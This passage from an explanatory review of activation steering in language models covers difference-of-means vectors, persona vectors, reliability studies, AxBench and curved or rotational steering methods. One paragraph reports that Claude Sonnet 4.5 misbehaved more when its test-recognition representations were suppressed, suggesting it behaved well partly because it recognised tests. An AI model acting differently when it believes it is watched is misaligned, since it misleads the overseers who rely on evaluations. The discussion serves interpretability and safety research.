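The subtraction matters because activations aren't centred on zero. Suppose ordinary text has a mean activation of (10, 0) and fantasy stories have a mean of (10, 1). Adding the fantasy mean would mostly add the 10 it shares with ordinary text. Mean-centring subtracts the ordinary mean, which leaves (0, 1). Jorgensen and his colleagues used the method to change a story's genre and reduce toxicity, and found that it also improved function vectors.

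Kai Konen and colleagues built style vectors in a similar way in 2024. To steer towards one emotion or writing style, they took the mean activation for texts in that style and subtracted the mean for texts in the other styles. These vectors worked better than ones trained by Subramani's method and took much less computation.

### The same arithmetic with a different reader

All these methods subtract one vector from another and add the result to a third, as word2vec analogies do. They differ in almost everything else:

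| | what is added | where | strength | what reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec analogy | offset between two words | a third word's vector | always 1 | a search for the nearest word |
| Activation Addition | difference between two prompts | first positions of the prompt, one layer | c, usually below 15 | the remaining layers |
| contrastive activation addition | difference of means over many pairs | every position after the prompt, one layer | usually 1 or −1 | the remaining layers |
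| inference-time intervention | difference of means for each head | 48 heads, at each prediction | about 15 standard deviations | the rest of the network |

Unlike the analogy test, steering has a strength that researchers can adjust. They can try many layers and strengths and keep the combination that works best, so a fair test has to use prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Steering also requires less precision than completing an analogy, which means picking one word from the whole vocabulary. A love vector succeeds if it makes the text more affectionate in any way. Schluter raised the possibility that a direction only separates capitals from countries. Such a direction couldn't complete an analogy, but it might steer a model towards mentioning capitals. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction affects the output, but not that activations form parallelograms.

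The remaining layers can also repair some of the disruption caused by adding a vector. When Turner's team added a wedding vector near the start or middle of a prompt, the text that followed was coherent, but when they added it at the end, where it acts directly on the next token, words such as "party" became likely immediately after "I went up to my friend and said".

### Persona vectors and tests before release

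By 2025, researchers were using steering vectors during training as well as afterwards. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the search for vectors that represent character traits, including sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, and "evil". Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model being studied then answers the same questions under both sets. The persona vector is the mean activation over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that don't.

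Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait while the model writes can weaken the trait, but it can also reduce the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues therefore tried adding the vector during training, on data that would otherwise teach the model the trait. When they removed the vector after training, the model showed less of the trait than one trained without the vector, and it kept more of its general ability than one steered after training. Their explanation is that the vector already shifts the model toward the trait, so training changes the weights less in that direction.

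The vectors can also detect a trait, because the dot product of an activation with a persona vector indicates how strongly the trait is present. Chen and colleagues used this to find training examples likely to produce unwanted traits. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 2's activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" had a positive component along the refusal vector.

Developers have also used steering to test models before releasing them. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would elsewhere. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising that a situation was artificial, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison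 with other vectors of similar size, because adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model's behaviour.

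## Where steering by addition fails

Panickssery and colleagues reported averages over 50 questions, which can hide failures. If a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 3 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the other half, the mean still rises by 1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question separately.

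They made vectors in the same way for 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about traits and attitudes, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a line to the log-odds of the target answer, and called its slope the steerability. Every set included some questions with a negative slope, where adding the vector made the target answer less likely. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

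Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled "A" or "B". Even with the letters balanced in the training questions, one corrigibility vector worked better when the target was "B", and a vector for knowing that one is a language model worked better when the target was "A". Balancing the letters keeps the vector from encoding either one, but the model can still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

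Tan and colleagues also made vectors with ordinary prompts, then tested them on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, especially with Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the extra instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer models towards things they don't already do.

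### Agreement among the differences

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in 2026, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations used to make the vectors. He used 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B Chat, making each vector from 250 pairs of activations and testing it on 500 new questions. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

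His first measure is how well the individual differences agree with their average. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − nᵢ be the difference between the two activations for question i, and let s be the steering vector, the mean of all the dᵢ. The agreement is the average of cos(dᵢ, s). If the differences all have the same length L, this simplifies to

agreement = |s| / L

because the average of dᵢ · s is s · s. With an agreement of 0.5, the steering vector is half as long as a typical difference, because much of what the questions contributed has cancelled out.

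His second measure is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along s, compared with their spread:

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical standard deviation)

Suppose the means are at −1 and 1 and both groups follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and a cut-off at 0 puts about 98% of activations on the correct side. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off puts only 69% on the correct side.

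Across the 36 behaviours, both measures correlated significantly with how much steering changed the answers on average and with how few answers it moved the wrong way. A shorter paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), also reports that agreement predicts how well steering works.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. His measurements fit that explanation, but they come from one layer of one model. He also found other directions that separated the two groups of activations with almost no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he fitted those directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points,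 a flat boundary can separate the groups even if the labels are random.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Even when a vector changes the output, a written instruction may work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

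The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues chose a vector's strength by trying 14 values on half the instructions for each concept, then tested on the other half.

They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The last column below gives the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

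| method | steering score (0 to 2) | detection |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of means and the linear classifier are equally good at detecting concepts, and better than every other method in the table, but both steer poorly, the classifier more so. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they tried to make LLaMA more truthful.

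ReFT-r1 also adds one vector to the activations, trained both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. Wu and colleagues added this vector in the same way as the difference of means, so its higher score must come from the vector itself. On the 2-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at the earlier of the two layers tested, close to the 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, it scored 0.630 at its better layer, far below the roughly 1.07 for prompting.

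The training examples may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it in response to separately chosen instructions. The difference between the two averages therefore includes any difference in how the two models write, much as White's first smile vector included some gender. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by using the same questions for both sets of examples.

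Making the vectors stronger didn't solve the problem, because larger coefficients made the answers follow the instruction less well for every method. In the earlier layers, even the concept rating fell after rising at first.

One of these results has since changed. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of many thousands. It learns the features without labels, so they have to be labelled afterwards. The labels in *AxBench* were generated automatically. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by checking which ones were active in posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as baseball. They also chose a separate strength for each feature.

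To steer, they set feature f to a fixed value α and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Since the autoencoder's output is a sum, this amounts to

x′ = x + (α − z) w

where z is the feature's current value and w its direction. It is still addition, but it adds less when the feature is already active.

With these labels, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA on the benchmark, but still not close to prompting. The comparison somewhat favours sparse autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and topics, and only features that passed a check of their effect on the output, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concepts were on their list. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

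### Present in the activations but hard to steer

The gap between detecting and steering suggests that a model can represent a concept in a form that doesn't directly affect its output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tries to measure this in advance by feeding the activation after a given layer straight into the model's output step, as Merullo and colleagues did to follow "Poland" turning into "Warsaw". A concept's linear accessibility at that layer is the share of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", for which this direct decoding already gives the right one-word answer. Calculating it requires no training or steering.

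To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 small families of prompts and used 24 of them in the main analysis. Each family has two classes of answer, about 22 items per class and the same sentence patterns. For each family, Billa subtracted the mean for prompts without the target answer from the mean for prompts with it, added the difference to the prompts without it at every layer, and recorded the largest rise in the target word's probability.

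Across the 24 families, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and this largest rise ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the continent family had a peak accessibility of 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. For families about odd and even numbers with accessibility below 0.05, the probability typically rose by less than 0.01. In an earlier comparison of families that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

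Concepts with no accessibility and no effect account for some of the high correlation. When Billa left out families with a peak of 0.1 or less, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

The explanation rests on the output step being roughly linear. If C stands for that step and d for the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the effect on a word depends on the score that C gives it when applied to d alone. Suppose a model records whether a number is odd in the second entry of its activation, while the output score for "odd" depends only on the first. The difference of means is then (0, 1). It separates odd from even numbers perfectly, but adding it doesn't change the score for "odd" at all.

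In a real model, later layers could still move the information from the second entry to the first. Billa suggests that this often takes a nonlinear step, which a fixed vector can't imitate. To look for information in this state, Billa trained a small extra network to correct each activation before the output step. On geography prompts in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 28% at the best layer without the correction to 100% with it. The model answered only 60% of these prompts correctly, so the extra network must have supplied some of the answers, and the activations may hold less information than the 100% suggests.

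In Billa's scheme, no form of steering will work at a layer where even the extra network can't recover the answer. If the network recovers it but direct decoding doesn't, the difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might succeed. If direct decoding recovers it, the difference of means should work.

A linear classifier does not detect this distinction. In Gemma 2 2B, the classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Adding the vector from London to Paris also had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

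Two families did not fit the pattern. One, about odd and even numbers, had an accessibility of 0.27, but its steering vector ranked thousands of other words above the target. The gender family had an accessibility of 0.50, yet steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that probability could still have risen much further, so the case still seems unexplained.

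The measure also fits single words better than general behaviour. Billa's factual concepts responded only in the last part of the network, while Panickssery and colleagues changed traits such as corrigibility most effectively at layer 13 of 32. Getting a model to name Paris requires making one word more likely, but a trait can affect the choice of many words and may need more of the later layers to turn it into text.

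### Days of the week

For some relations, the right vector depends on the starting point. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Joshua Engels and others, which found that the days of the week form a circle in language models' activations. No single offset can exactly represent "next day", because seven steps must return to the starting day. An offset that moves one day to the next along the circle would move most other days off it.

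Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day 51.4° further round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives

(−0.90, 0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 1.21)

The nearest day to this point is still Thursday, and the distance to Friday has grown from 0.87 to 1.69.

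Averaging over more pairs makes the result worse. With all seven pairs, the first days and the second days each cover the whole week, so the difference between their means is exactly zero.

A rotation by 51.4° gives the right answer every time:

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

This is the kind of matrix that Hernandez and colleagues used for facts, so the circle is a problem for addition but not for linear methods in general. No single vector can be added to every day to give the next day, but addition can still steer a model towards one particular day. For example, a vector that points from the centre of the circle towards Friday favours Friday whatever the starting day.

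### Steering along a curve

A circle also shows why a large coefficient can do damage. Suppose a model's normal activations lie on a circle of radius r, and a steering vector points straight along the edge. After a step of length c, the activation is off the circle by

√(r² + c²) − r

With r = 10 and c = 5, the distance from the circle is 1.2, and with c = 10 it is 4.1. Doubling the coefficient therefore more than triples the distance from anything the model normally produces, and the later layers have had no training on such activations. Generators had a similar problem with latent vectors of unusual length. The same step lands farther from a smaller circle, at a distance of 4.1 when r = 1 and c = 5.

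Raval and colleagues therefore proposed steering along a curve. Their method, Curveball, works in five steps:

1. Extend the activations with products of their entries, such as x², xy and y², and find the principal components of the extended vectors. (The program does this indirectly, without writing all the products out.)
2. Calculate the difference of means between the two groups in this new space.
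3. Convert the current activation into the new space and move it in that direction.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary activation, which can be done only approximately.
5. Add back whatever part of the original activation the conversion had lost.

A straight step in the new space usually becomes a curved path in the old space, and the path's length and direction depend on where the step starts.

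On artificial data made from patches of a sphere, Curveball did about as well as straight addition when the curvature was low and much better when it was high. This is unsurprising, because Raval and colleagues built the data to be curved and tried steps many times longer than the smallest sphere's radius.

They also measured curvature in real activations by training autoencoders on them and computing the ratio of curved to straight distances, which was often well above 1. But they defined the straight distance using latent vectors and the curved distance using decoded activations. A decoder that doubled every vector would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space, so a high ratio doesn't by itself prove that activations are curved.

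The more useful test is on language models. The first four rows below give the largest rise in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the last four give the rise in a judge's rating out of 100.

| | Phi 3.5 mini, straight | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
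| self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball does better than straight addition in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. Some of its wins are large, but they don't establish that it beats well-tuned straight addition. On Phi, straight addition barely changed any of the four behaviours, even though it changed all four styles of writing by at least 61 points. The behaviours may be strongly curved in Phi, or the layer or strengths may not have suited straight addition. Raval and colleagues used one layer in each model, chosen because it separated the concepts well, but Billa's results suggest that good separation is a poor guide to where steering will work.

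To explain why the method works, they grouped Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters and calculated a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall vector, which fits the scattered differences Braun found. But corrigibility is the one behaviour in Llama for which straight addition did better than the curved method, so different local directions evidently don't guarantee that a curved method will work better.

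### Relations as rotations

In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) modeled changes to whole sentences as rotations. They worked with embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector rather than generating text. The vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and the shortest path between two of them along its surface is an arc.

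The method starts from pairs such as a sentence and its negation. For each pair, it rotates the sphere so that the first sentence lands on a fixed reference point, and records the direction and length of the arc to the second. It then averages these arcs. To negate a new sentence, it rotates the average arc back so that it starts at that sentence, and follows it to the end.

For short arcs, moving along the arc is nearly the same as adding a vector and rescaling the result to length 1. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.2 and rescaling gives an angle of 0.197 radians, compared with 0.2 radians (11°) for an arc of the same length. At length 1, the angles are 0.785 and 1 radian. The larger difference is that the direction of the step depends on the starting sentence, whereas ordinary addition uses the same direction everywhere.

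Negation was the most consistent of the three changes tested, ahead of politeness and turning a statement into a condition. For negation, the average cosine between the predicted vector and the real one was 0.788 across seven languages and three embedding models. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the original sentences were to their negations. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so returning the original vector unchanged could also get a high cosine, just as Linzen's program did well on plurals by staying near the first word.

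Freenor and Alvarez compared their method with mean difference vectors, a version of addition adapted to the sphere. But the score measures how well a method predicts one embedding from another, so it doesn't show whether rotation would beat well-tuned addition at changing what a language model writes.

### Adding two vectors at once

If steering were additive, adding a vector for humour and a vector for brevity would make a model both funny and brief. At the last layer, the changes in log-odds add up exactly if we ignore normalisation. In earlier layers, the effects might not add up, for at least two reasons.

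If two steering vectors aren't orthogonal, adding them changes the strength of each. For example, if both have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, their sum has a component of only 0.5 along each, so each loses half its strength. If the cosine is 0.5, the component is 1.5, and both effects may be stronger than intended.

When two vectors are added, normalisation also shrinks the part of the result along each one. In the earlier rescaling example, adding one vector of length 1 gave a part of 0.71 along it. Adding a second vector of the same length, at right angles to the first and to the activation, gives a part of 0.58 along each. Both effects should appear, but each is weaker than it would be alone, and less of the original activation remains.

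In 2024, Teun van der Weij, Massimo Poesio and Nandi Schoots tested whether steering vectors for several behaviours, including wealth-seeking and a preference for immediate rewards, could be used together. Combining the vectors into a single one was largely unsuccessful, but adding separate vectors at different places in the network at the same time was more promising.

Todd and colleagues had more success with sums of function vectors, but each sum was meant to produce one new task rather than two separate effects, and the sums failed on French. Freenor and Alvarez report that their rotations give consistent results in any order. Vectors added at the same layer always do, since v₁ + v₂ = v₂ + v₁, but getting the same result in either order doesn't guarantee that both changes show up in the text.

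Even a single vector can have unintended effects. Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety behaviour, although Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found this weakening to be largely separable from the intended effect.

### Poor vectors, layers or data

Defenders of steering by addition can reply that many of these failures come from poor vectors, unsuitable layers or bad datasets. Tan and colleagues suggested that their own datasets may have been too small or too low in quality for the behaviours that did not respond to steering.

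The reply is strongest for the choice of vector and layer. ReFT-r1 also adds a vector, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so a poor score for one vector doesn't show that addition itself fails. Billa's London and Paris example failed at the usual middle layer but worked at a later one. Later layers aren't always better, though. In *AxBench*, the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and 0.158 at layer 31.

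Dataset size seems a less likely cause. Braun made vectors from random subsets of his data and compared each with a vector made from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, vectors made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector, so more examples of the same kind would hardly have changed them.

He also tried to improve the training prompts by testing seven versions, which differed in whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer itself. The vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well overall. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the version. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one version also tended to be hard with the others.

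This experiment also complicates Braun's explanation. Instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more closely, but steering didn't become more reliable. Perhaps the instructions and examples mainly added the same large shift to every difference, which would raise the agreement without bringing the vector any closer to what the model uses when it answers. If so, agreement would still help to compare behaviours for one kind of prompt, but raising it wouldn't make the vectors better.

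Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in Llama and Qwen. Some behaviours may have no single direction in either model. Alternatively, because both models answered the same questions, some sets of questions may be poor tests of the behaviour they name. Writing new questions for the hardest behaviours and testing the same models again would help to tell these explanations apart.
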